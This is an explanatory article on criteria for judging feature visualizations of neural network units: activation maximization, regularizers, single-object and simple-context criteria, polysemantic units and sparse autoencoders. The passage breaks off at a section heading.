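# Criteria for judging the quality of feature visualizations of neural network units

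## What is a feature visualization, and why does its quality need judging?

A feature visualization is an image that an algorithm builds from scratch to make one unit of a neural network respond as strongly as possible. People use the image to infer what the unit detects, such as an edge at a certain angle, a texture, a wheel or a dog's face. The technique dates from 2009 and belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take a photograph and score each class on a list. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

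The same unit can yield many different feature visualizations, depending on how the researcher sets up the algorithm. There is no correct image to compare them with, so researchers need criteria for judging which ones are good.

### Units, channels and activations

GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, passes a photograph through a stack of layers. One of the middle layers, mixed4a, holds several hundred filters. Each filter slides across the image and produces a number at every position, high where its pattern is present and low elsewhere. The grid of numbers from one filter is a channel, and each number in the grid is the output of one neuron. A "unit" can be either a channel or a neuron. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image; for a channel, researchers take the sum or average over all positions. They mostly study channels, because a network can have millions of neurons,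 while GoogLeNet has a little over 5,000 channels in its main layers.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), whose method researchers still use, examines unit 143 of mixed4a. This channel activates strongly for photographs of dog fur, and also for a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble fur.

The obvious way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These dataset examples are real and varied, and a researcher can also look at photographs that activate the unit only a little. Their weakness is that objects often appear together in photographs. In an example from the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, a channel's top photographs show a dog and a tennis ball, so the channel may respond to the dog, the ball or both. The dataset may not contain a photograph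 that would show which. Researchers also tend to look at only the nine strongest examples. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that these may show just one of several kinds of input that activate the unit.

Olah and colleagues argue that synthesizing an image can separate what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies the cause. An algorithm that starts from nothing should draw a tennis ball only if the ball raises the activation.

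### From noise to image

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues credits the method to a 2009 report by Erhan, Bengio and others, who called it activation maximization. Write x for the image, as a long list of pixel values, and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit. The task is to find the x that makes

a(x) − λR(x)

as large as possible. R(x) is the regularizer, a number that grows as the image departs from what photographs look like, and λ sets how heavily that counts against the activation. The basic form of the problem has only the first term.

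No formula gives the answer directly, so the algorithm climbs towards it:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Work backwards through the network to find, for every pixel and colour, how much the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises a(x) − λR(x).
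5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation passes some threshold or the steps run out.

In symbols, with ε for the size of the step, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · (∂a(xₜ)/∂x − λ · ∂R(xₜ)/∂x).

(The survey uses a separate step size for the penalty instead of λ, which is equivalent.) The procedure resembles training a network, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for each image; Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000. Either way, the procedure at best reaches a local peak, an image that no small change improves. Other peaks certainly exist, and some may be higher.

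### Why the plain version produces noise

With λ at zero, the method raises the unit's activation, but the resulting image doesn't help a person understand the unit. The survey's example is the output unit for "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, a variant of the early classifier AlexNet. The algorithm starts from noise and increases the unit's activation, and the network classifies the result as a bell pepper. To a person, the result still looks like noise because it consists of high-frequency artifacts, fine patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a viewer.

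Part of the explanation is the number of possible images. CaffeNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so the algorithm has about 155,000 numbers to set, and hardly any of the possible combinations resemble a photograph. Another part is the gradient, which often has large components at fine scales, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, whereas natural photographs consist mostly of broad, slow changes of light and colour. Olah and colleagues trace some of this fine-scale pattern to the operations that shrink an image within the network by skipping or merging neighbouring positions, each of which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They say they do not fully understand the rest.

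The same sensitivity produces adversarial examples, which are photographs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network mislabel them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualizes directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and reports that naive optimization still often gives high-frequency artifacts.

### Four remedies

Olah and colleagues survey how researchers have dealt with the noise. They count three families of regularizers and treat a change of coordinates separately because they are not sure it is a regularizer.

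Frequency penalties directly discourage fine patterns. The most common is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. With that sum as R(x), a speckled image gets a large penalty and a smooth one almost none. Blurring the image slightly at every step amounts to a penalty that is larger for finer patterns. Both methods also discourage real edges, to different degrees.

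Random transformations change the image rather than the objective. Before each step, the algorithm slightly shifts, scales and rotates the image, so only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. A speckle that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops working after a shift of a few pixels, but a patch of fur still activates the unit. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5 per cent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels. *Probing the Probes* uses the same technique. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with total variation and a penalty on large pixel values. It applies this combination to sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a layer's activations that a second trained network picks out as candidates for single concepts.

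A learned prior replaces these rules of thumb with a model of what photographs look like. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses a generator, a network that turns a short code into a realistic image. The algorithm searches for the code y that maximizes a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, where G(y) is the generator's image and λ is only 0.005, so it can only produce images that the generator can draw. The results look more like photographs than those of any other family of methods, which makes it hard for a viewer to tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by training classifiers on photographs that they had cut up, recoloured or blurred. Visualizations of these classifiers showed the same defects, so the generator does not entirely determine how the images look, but the test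 does not show how much it adds in an ordinary case.

Optimization in Fourier space adjusts the waves that make up an image rather than its pixels. Broad waves carry large areas of light and dark, and fine ones carry edges and grain. The method rescales the waves to put all frequencies on the same scale, and it also separates colours that normally vary together. The local maxima stay the same, but the search takes a different path and may end at a different one. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether this only speeds up the search. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving if run long enough, which suggests that it does, but the change of coordinates still seems to reduce fine patterns when every other regularizer is switched off. MACO, a later method from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), holds the strength of every wave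 at a value typical of natural images and lets the algorithm change only how the waves line up.

### One unit, many pictures

All these methods fall on a scale from unregularized noise to dataset examples. Weak regularization adds little to the picture beyond what comes from the network, but the result may look little like the images the network receives in use. Strong regularization gives realistic pictures but can bring the tennis ball back in, since a model of photographs has also learned which things tend to appear together. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) is well towards the strong end. It adjusts the image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as they have for a set of real reference photographs, rather than maximizing the unit's activation.

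Nobody has shown that any one point on this line is the right one, and the choice changes the picture. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows the results of seven methods side by side for the same output units of CaffeNet. For the bell pepper unit, several methods scatter pieces of pepper over the image, while others come closer to a coherent whole. A reader might conclude from the scattered images that the network has learned only shiny green skin, and from the more coherent ones that it has learned the shape of a pepper.

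Even a single method can produce different pictures of the same unit. When Olah and colleagues visualized unit 143 in the ordinary way, they got two eyes and downward-curving edges, much like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. Only the fur was common to all of them. Image size matters too. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) enlarged the input image 3.5 times for output units of the classifier Inception-V3, also ran more steps, and obtained pictures that mix patterns from several angles and scales.

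The image with the highest activation is not necessarily the best visualization, even though the method maximizes activation. Nguyen and colleagues, using the generator, found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its visualization was. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports something similar for a model that predicts brain activity. For the part of the model that represents the brain's face area, the run with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the cleanest face came from another run. This result covers only one brain area and a handful of runs, but it agrees with the earlier one. The practical advice is to run the algorithm several times and choose by looking at the images.

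Researchers do choose by looking, even while they are still tuning the algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of λ, step size and number of steps, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. *Feature Visualization*, an essay from the explainability research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, objects to what people infer from such images. The algorithm adjusts the image to raise the activation, but researchers adjust the algorithm until its images make sense to them, so the fact that the images make sense is poor evidence that the network's units detect things people can understand. The essay accepts that all science involves some tuning and that the images can still suggest a hypothesis about a unit, but it argues that they cannot also serve as the test of that hypothesis.

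The essay also objects that everyone removes the noise on the assumption that these fine patterns play no part when the network processes real photographs, which nobody has conclusively proved. If the assumption is wrong, removing the patterns hides part of what the unit responds to. This seems a fair worry, though a picture of pure noise would not help anyone find out whether the patterns matter.

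### Four criteria for the picture, and three questions about it

When researchers explain why one picture is better than another, four properties keep coming up.

- The image should show a single object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, designed a regularizer that favours one central object over repeated fragments, such as ostrich heads without bodies.
- The context should be simple, with little around the object that has no bearing on the unit; *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* (2023) goes as far as training classifiers on photographs without their backgrounds.
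- Boundaries should be clear, and Nguyen and colleagues prefer total variation to blurring for this reason.
- There should be fine detail, which they count, along with natural colour and overall coherence, among the merits of their own best images.

These criteria come from separate works with different aims, and the field has no agreed checklist. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* comes closest to stating them together, but does so while arguing for a method. In 2025, Görgün and colleagues noted that clearly defined metrics were still missing.

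All four describe only the picture, not the unit. A picture with one crisp, detailed object on a plain background may still be wrong about the unit, and if a unit responds to several unrelated things, no picture of that kind may represent it accurately. It therefore helps to judge three qualities separately. An image is readable if a person can say what it shows. Görgün and colleagues tested this with 58 people, whose tasks included describing a visualization in a word or a short phrase. An image is predictive if it helps a person predict how the unit will respond, for example which of two new photographs will activate it more. An image is faithful if it reflects what the unit responds to on natural images.

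The answers can differ for the same picture. The first image of unit 143 is readable, because most people would see the top of a dog's head. It is partly faithful, because dogs' heads have fur. But anyone who used it to predict the unit's response to the spoon would wrongly expect a low activation.

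## Should the image show a single object?

By this criterion, a good feature visualization shows one whole, recognizable thing, such as an ostrich with its head, neck and body joined. Activation maximization often fails to produce one. For the output unit "beacon", methods before 2016 produced several lighthouses, or patches of lighthouse, all over the image. For animals, they could produce eyes without faces. The pieces can also differ too much in colour, scale and viewing angle to belong to one scene.

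Nguyen and colleagues, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, want fewer fragments because people can then tell more easily what the unit detects, and because the image then looks more like the photographs in the training set. The second reason depends on the dataset. An ImageNet photograph of a beacon usually shows one lighthouse near the middle, but a network trained on street scenes would have learned from crowded pictures, so a single centred object would not be typical.

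### Why fragments repeat

At each step, the gradient for the ostrich unit strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones elsewhere. Both changes raise the activation, and the algorithm can't apply one without the other because the gradient has only one value for each colour channel of each pixel.

Nguyen and colleagues hypothesized that mixtures of unlike parts have a different cause, and designed their method to test this. A unit can respond to several visually distinct kinds of input, which they call facets, and the objective doesn't specify which one to draw. For example, a unit for the class "bell pepper" has to respond to red, yellow and green peppers, whole and cut open, alone and in groups. One corner of the image may develop towards a red pepper while another develops towards a sliced green one.

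When the unit is a channel, the objective is the sum or average of its activations over all positions. If the channel responds to fur, a second patch of fur raises the objective about as much as the first did, and an image with fur everywhere scores highest. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* uses this objective for most of its images. The repeated patterns in those images result from the objective and are little evidence of whether the unit detects one thing or several.

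### A separate starting image for each facet

Multifaceted feature visualization leaves the objective alone and changes the image from which the search starts. For an output unit of CaffeNet, Nguyen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the unit's class.
2. Run each photograph through the network and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer. Photographs that the network processes similarly get similar lists of numbers.
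3. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most, and then to two with t-SNE, which lays the photographs out on a plane with similar ones close together.
4. Divide the plane into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel. The result is a blur with the cluster's typical colours and layout.
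6. Run activation maximization from that blur instead of from noise, with total variation and small random shifts as regularizers.

For a hidden unit, the method starts with the 1,000 images or image patches that activate it most, out of 50,000 images held back from training.

The method gives ten pictures per unit. For the bell pepper unit, different pictures show a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, green peppers on the plant and green peppers on a cutting board. For the grocery store unit, the pictures include rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of the shop from the car park. The network ranks "grocery store" second for two of these pictures, behind "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other. This is understandable, since many real photographs in the class show little except rows of fruit.

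Some of these pictures rightly contain several objects, since no single object represents a grocery store. The method is better described as producing one kind of scene per picture than one object.

Nguyen and colleagues designed a second technique, centre-biased regularization, to favour a single object directly. They had noticed that strong smoothing gives a blurry image with one object in the middle, so they start with such an image and sharpen it in five phases. In the first three phases, of 150 steps each, they weaken the smoothing and enlarge the canvas from 227 to 327 pixels a side, while the algorithm works only on windows near the centre. Another 30 steps sharpen only the middle, and a final ten even out the sharpness across the image. The technique makes a single object more likely but doesn't guarantee one. For the milk can unit, it gives one can where the earlier method gave several.

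### How good is the evidence of improvement?

The evidence for both techniques consists of side-by-side comparisons with pictures from earlier methods. Nguyen and colleagues used the classes from earlier papers instead of picking favourable ones, and found their own images more natural in colour and more coherent overall. They call this judgement subjective and invite readers to decide for themselves. They chose the pictures of hidden units by hand to show their variety. None of this measures whether the pictures help people understand a unit. *Feature Visualization* says the approach has had only limited success at showing a unit's variety.

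Some of the image's coherence may come from the starting blur rather than the unit, because the blur already has the colours and layout of real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues considered whether the algorithm recovers one of the averaged photographs, and tested this by starting from blends of two. The algorithm usually produced one facet or the other and rarely a hybrid. But when it started from a single ostrich photograph, it produced an image with more than one ostrich, so it keeps the general scheme and redraws the subject.

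Adding the centre bias to this method did not substantially improve the results, perhaps because the blur already provides the usual ImageNet layout. If so, a single centred object in one of these pictures partly reflects how people take photographs.

When the search started from a stuffed pepper, it produced a whole pepper. The unit may never have learned to detect stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common in training that the search reaches them from almost any starting point. Or the two kinds may be too similar, in features such as shiny skin and colour, for the starting point to matter. The picture of a whole pepper would look the same in all three cases.

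### What one clean object can hide

The main objection to the criterion is that an image of a single object can hide what else activates the unit. For example, some photographs of leopards and lizards strongly activate the ostrich unit. When Nguyen and colleagues started the search from the average of a cluster made up mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, the algorithm moved away from it and produced ostriches. A picture of one ostrich is easy to read but gives no hint of the other animals. This unit is not very unusual, because the nine photographs that activate an output unit most strongly usually include at least one from another class, even though the image set contains 50 or more from the right one.

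*Feature Visualization* answers the objection with a diversity term, the part of the objective that rewards differences between images generated together. It is hard to define these differences so that moving the same dog's head to another corner doesn't count as one.

The definition comes from artistic style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the manner of another. Write Fᵢ(p) for the output of filter i at position p in some layer. For each image, the Gram matrix is a table with one entry for every pair of filters:

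Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p)

An entry is large when filters i and j respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records which patterns occur together and discards where they occur. Write vec(G) for the table written out as one long list. For images m and n, the diversity term is

C = −Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ [vec(Gₘ) · vec(Gₙ)] / [‖vec(Gₘ)‖ ‖vec(Gₙ)‖]

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. The minus sign turns similarity into a penalty.

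For example, a layer might have two filters, one for fur and one for eyes. In the first image, the filters respond at only one position, where the fur filter outputs 3 and the eye filter 4, so the image's table written as a list is (9, 12, 12, 16). In the second image, the fur filter outputs 5 and the eye filter 0, which gives (25, 0, 0, 0). As vectors, both lists have length 25, so their similarity is 225/625, or 0.36. The double sum counts the pair twice, so C is −0.72. Two copies of the first image would give −2. The term therefore favours drawing fur once with eyes and once without, provided that both images still activate the unit.

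This term produced the eyeless pictures of unit 143, the dog-fur channel. The dog's head, the most object-like part of the original picture, was also the misleading part. The same term reveals four kinds of curve for unit 97 of mixed4a, and several kinds of ball for unit 9 of the later layer mixed5a.

The diversity term pushes the images to differ, which can add things that have nothing to do with the unit. *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. An eye in one picture out of four is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes, while fur in all four is much better evidence that it responds to fur. The term can also separate images along unnatural lines. For the ball unit, footballs would ideally be in one picture and tennis balls in another, but the term doesn't favor that division. Clustering real photographs might produce it.

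### Facets of one concept, or several concepts?

Looking for what all the pictures share works for unit 143 and fails for unit 55 of mixed4e. With the diversity term, this unit gives cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They reject the idea that cars and cats have some subtle property in common that the unit detects, because the visualizations show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. (The two lists don't quite agree on the animals, even though Olah and Schubert worked on both articles.)

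A unit of this kind is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. The grocery store unit is multifaceted but not polysemantic, since its shelves and shopfronts belong to one concept. Several coherent pictures and one label describe it well. Any single label for unit 55 is wrong about most of what activates it, and a picture of a single object can lead readers to choose such a label. The distinction also matters to people who trace how units combine because, as *Zoom In* points out, a connection between two units with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections.

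Both kinds occur in CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with their captions, which Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One of its neurons responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and the written word "spider". These inputs look very different, but all relate to Spider-Man. In a sample of 50 neurons from one late layer, the researchers judged 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6 per cent uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the share of interpretable neurons in the layer could be anywhere between 64 and 88 per cent.

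Goh developed a way to choose which facet of such a neuron to visualize. According to slides on the work, the researcher trains a simple classifier to recognize one kind of image, such as faces or text, and adds the classifier's output to the objective. OpenAI, where Goh did the work, lists the facets as text, faces, logos, architecture, indoor scenes and nature. Each picture can then be coherent without representing everything the neuron responds to, but a facet that nobody requests will not appear.

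It is sometimes unclear whether a unit responds to one concept or several. Nguyen and colleagues visualized a hidden unit of CaffeNet and got an image that looks like a turtle crossed with a scuba diver. The photographs that activate the unit most include turtles, divers, whales and sharks, which suggested "something underwater". But bells, human faces and trucks also activate it. The unit may respond to several concepts, or to a round outline like that of diving goggles, which most of these photographs contain. Nguyen and colleagues applied two methods that mark the pixels responsible for a unit's activation, but neither showed which explanation is right.

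### Splitting the unit

If one image cannot represent a polysemantic unit, the problem may be the unit rather than the image. A common explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, which *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes as the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept is then spread over several neurons, each of which helps represent several concepts. On this view, a researcher should first find better units and then visualize those.

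Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split a neuron according to what feeds into it. They assume that a neuron which responds to both dogs and mazes receives its input from different neurons in the two cases. For each of the 100 images that activate neuron k most strongly, they compute how much every neuron i in the layer below contributes:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here A is a neuron's activation, so the contribution is the lower neuron's activation multiplied by the effect that a small change in that activation would have on neuron k. They sort the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters with k-means and treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. A new image belongs to the virtual neuron with the nearest cluster centre.

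In ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, this method separates images of lipstick from images of wild boar in one neuron, and printed letters from orcas in another. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the images within each cluster are and how far apart the clusters are. Their clusters were purer than those from an earlier method that uses the activations of the neuron's own layer. A similar measurement before any splitting suggests that most of the 2,048 neurons they studied are fairly pure and that a few hundred are markedly polysemantic.

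*PURE* uses the term "feature visualizations" for cropped photographs, not synthesized images. Its results show that the split produces tidier groups of photographs, but not that activation maximization would then produce cleaner images of objects. CLIP is also a questionable measure of which photographs belong together. Neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, although the network appears to treat them as the same thing. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate what looks different or what the network treats as different. A viewer who insists on one recognizable object would, like CLIP, separate the windmills from the dogs and conclude that neuron 271 responds to two things.

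Sparse autoencoders replace neurons altogether. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how strongly it is present for a given image, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the size of the fᵢ, so most of them are zero for any one image. To visualize a feature, the researcher maximizes fᵢ instead of a neuron's activation.

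Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). One neuron in layer mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the double feature grew weaker and the single ones stronger, which suggests that the double feature was a shortcoming of the autoencoder. The autoencoder split another neuron, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a fur detector. Gorton offers these as examples and does not claim to have tested systematically how typical they are.

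*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between pictures of raw channels and pictures of sparse autoencoder features. It applies the same procedure to both, with five random seeds each, in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images by removing noise in many steps. Raw channel 25 gave a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and the photographs and paintings that activate it show dogs, cats and bears. Raw channel 1214 gave butterfly shapes at one stage of the noise removal and noise that changed with the seed at two others. Feature 10331 gave human figures at two of the three stages, and other features gave roses and cables.

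This supports the view that a jumble can come from a badly chosen unit, but the support has limits, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski partly acknowledge. They judged the images by eye and covered only one layer. The search started from an image that the model had generated with the feature artificially boosted. Without that start, both versions produced only noise, so some of the coherence may again come from the starting image. They also report that the jumbled pictures push the raw channels far above their normal range, to 14.3 against a usual 3 to 5 for channel 25, and conclude that the search found artificial peaks. But one of their clearest features reached 10.6 against a usual maximum of 3 to 4, so exceeding the normal range can't be what separates the jumbled pictures from the clear ones.

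Their feature 14 shows why a jumbled image shouldn't be overinterpreted. Weak regularization produced a muddy texture like a crowd, but larger random shifts and rotations produced a cable for the same unit, which matched its dataset examples.

Sparse autoencoder features may not be the right units either. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) returns to the curve detectors of InceptionV1 and finds that both neurons and autoencoder features split up a range of orientations that the network represents as continuous. Its method lets a single feature have several dimensions, and one such feature covers curves at every angle. A clean picture of one curve would show only one point in that range. A row of pictures showing the curve at successive angles would represent the feature better than any single picture.

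### Units that have no object to show

A neuron in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, which may contain part of an outline or some grass but probably not a whole animal. The curve detectors respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, whether the lines belong to a plate or a wheel. High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of the patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which often happens where an object in focus meets a blurred background. If a visualization of one of these units showed a whole object, the object would most likely come from the regularizer.

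Units that respond to textures also don't need an object in the image. Unit 143 responds to fur, and a patch of fur alone represents it better than a dog does. Features in later layers can also lack an object. The visualizations of feature 9984 in Szokalski and Modrzejewski's work show coloured strokes from top left to bottom right, for every seed shown and at every stage. The images that activate it share no object or texture, only a composition along that diagonal. This visualization would be one of the worst in the study by the single-object criterion, but it is probably the most informative, because the pattern isn't obvious from the dataset examples alone.

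Even when a unit detects an object, its visualization need not show a physically possible one. *Zoom In* describes a unit that responds to dogs' heads seen from any direction. Its visualization has impossible geometry, yet Olah and colleagues find it very informative, and the dataset examples support their reading. Although mixing different views of a head would be a fault in a picture meant to look like a dog, it fairly summarizes a unit that responds to all of those views. The single-object criterion therefore makes most sense for output units, and for late units that respond to one kind of object in one typical view.

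### How to check for it

The simplest check is to count the separate objects or fragments in the image. Viewers could do this, or a researcher could run an object detector, although a detector trained on photographs may be unreliable on synthetic images. The count should match the number of objects in the images that activate the unit. The photographs suggest one object for a beacon and several for one facet of the bell pepper unit, and for some units the right number is zero. Nguyen and colleagues report far fewer duplicated fragments with the centre bias, but support this with pictures rather than a count.

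Running the algorithm from different seeds shows whether the object is stable. The noise for raw channel 1214 changed between seeds, which was a reason not to trust any one of its pictures. But a unit with many facets can still produce the same image every time, since Erhan and others found in 2009 that different random starts usually led to the same image. Nguyen and colleagues got the turtle with goggles again even when they started from averaged photographs of human faces or cars.

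The object in an image can also come from the seed. While choosing starting images, Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw something like a house for one channel, then found the same pattern for unrelated channels with the same seed. A careful check therefore includes both varying the seed for one unit and keeping it fixed across several units, to identify patterns that depend on the seed and not on the unit.

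An image of a single object can hide other things that the unit responds to. A researcher can check for these by clustering the dataset images that activate the unit and seeing whether each sizeable cluster has a visualization that resembles it. Scores can help to find the units that most need this check. Dreyer and colleagues subtract the average distance within clusters from the average distance between them, and a large difference suggests a polysemantic neuron. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no outside model such as CLIP, and finds that it largely agrees with scores based on one.

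The groups are not a perfect reference. Someone has to choose how many to use, and Dreyer and colleagues found neurons with three meanings that two clusters could not separate properly. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), the images that activate a feature most strongly explain it well only when it responds to something confined to one part of the image, and may fail for features spread over the whole image, such as a diagonal composition. The strongest examples alone can also make a unit look purer than it is, so Gorton divides the range from zero to a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and samples images from each.

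## Should the context be simple?

By this criterion, a picture of a single object should include surroundings only if the unit responds to them. For a lawn mower unit, the algorithm might leave the background grey, draw grass, or draw grass with a fence behind it. A viewer can't tell from the picture alone whether the unit responds to the fence, and may well count it as part of what the unit detects.

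The criterion doesn't require an empty background. Grass belongs in the picture if it raises the activation, and researchers can measure whether it does.

### Causes and correlates

*Feature Visualization* uses four channels of layer mixed4a to illustrate its claim that optimization separates causes from correlates. The photographs that most activate unit 6 show baseballs, but the synthesized image suggests stripes. The captions for the other three units each give two possibilities: animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky. The last pair, for unit 492, is the most relevant to context because the candidate cause, the sky, is the background. Someone who had only the photographs might treat the sky as context and crop it away.

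The captions are questions, and the article reports no measurement that answers them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues make the stronger claim that a visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the image "was added to cause the neuron to fire more". This is roughly true when λ is zero, but the usual remedies for noise also change pixels for other reasons. A total variation penalty smooths the image, which can blur a tree but can't add one, while a model of photographs can add a tree.

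Even when the claim holds, a viewer can't tell how much each thing in the image contributes. The algorithm adds anything that raises the activation at all, so grass could cover half the image and account for only one per cent of the response.

The choice of objective also affects how much context appears. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image synthesized for the output unit "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. To find what is specific to one unit, they suggest maximizing its share of the layer's response:

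sᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and the sum runs over all units in the layer. If grass raised every activation by the same amount, sᵢ would not change, so maximizing sᵢ would not favor grass. Maximizing aᵢ alone would favor it, because the whole increase in aᵢ would count. But according to *Feature Visualization*, the easiest way to raise sᵢ is often to lower the other activations, and the images tend to look worse.

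### Lawn mowers and dumbbells

The lawn mower example comes from the 2016 work in which Nguyen and colleagues introduced their generator. A photograph of a mower on grass is ambiguous in the same way as one of a dog with a tennis ball. They argue that if an image synthesized from scratch for the lawn mower unit also contains grass, a researcher can be more confident that the unit has learned to use grass. Their image does contain grass, so by this argument, removing it to simplify the picture would remove information about the unit.

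Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe a similar case in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. When they synthesized images of dumbbells from a classifier, the dumbbells had a weightlifter's arms attached. They guess that no training image showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Although the images depict dumbbells poorly, they are useful visualizations of the unit because they reveal a fault in what the network learned. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest using visualizations to find and correct such faults.

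The dumbbells are better evidence than the lawn mower. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe constraining the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. This constraint contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the classifier. The lawn mower image came from a generator that had itself learned from ImageNet photographs, so the grass could have come from the generator. Neither work reports removing the context and measuring the activation again, so it is unclear how much the arms or the grass contributed.

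### How a learned prior adds context

The generator G learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 activations of a late layer in CaffeNet. Its training rewarded images that matched the original photograph, that produced similar activations in a comparison network, and that another network could not tell from real photographs. G therefore had to learn which surroundings usually go with which objects.

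The algorithm then adjusts the code y, and the pixels follow. The effect of a small increase in the code's k-th number is

∂a(G(y))/∂yₖ = Σₚ (∂a/∂xₚ) · (∂Gₚ/∂yₖ)

The sum runs over all pixels p. The first factor is the effect of pixel p on the unit, and the second is the effect of the code number on pixel p. Suppose increasing one code number adds both a mower and a lawn to the image. If the mower's pixels raise the activation and the lawn's pixels have no effect on it, the sum is positive, so the algorithm increases the number and the lawn appears with the mower. A search over separate pixels would not change the lawn's pixels, because their slopes are zero.

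The same property that can keep an object in its usual setting, such as a mower on a lawn, also helps with the single-object criterion. Nguyen and colleagues found that codes from earlier layers, where each number describes a small area, typically produced highly repeated fragments. Codes from later layers produced much more coherent pictures, which they suggest is because these codes represent the number, place and size of objects across the whole image.

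The survey describes activation maximization in terms of probability, which gives the same result without any particular generator. Write p(x) for how probable an image is as a photograph and p(c|x) for the probability that the network assigns to class c. The method favours images for which

p(x, c) = p(x) · p(c|x)

is high. Take two images to which the network assigns "lawn mower" with equal probability, one with the mower on grass and one with it on grey. If the first is 50 times as probable as a photograph (an invented figure), its product is 50 times as high. The method then strongly favours the grass, although the grass makes no difference to the unit.

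Nguyen and colleagues checked their generator with classifiers trained on cut-up, recoloured or blurred photographs. This doesn't test the effect of context, because all three changes leave the mower and its lawn in the same training image. A test that did would train a classifier on mowers pasted onto sand, for example, and see whether the generator still drew a lawn. The method of Görgün and colleagues may have the same weakness, since it matches activations to those of real reference photographs. If those photographs show mowers on lawns, a matching image probably needs something like a lawn.

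### When the background is part of the feature

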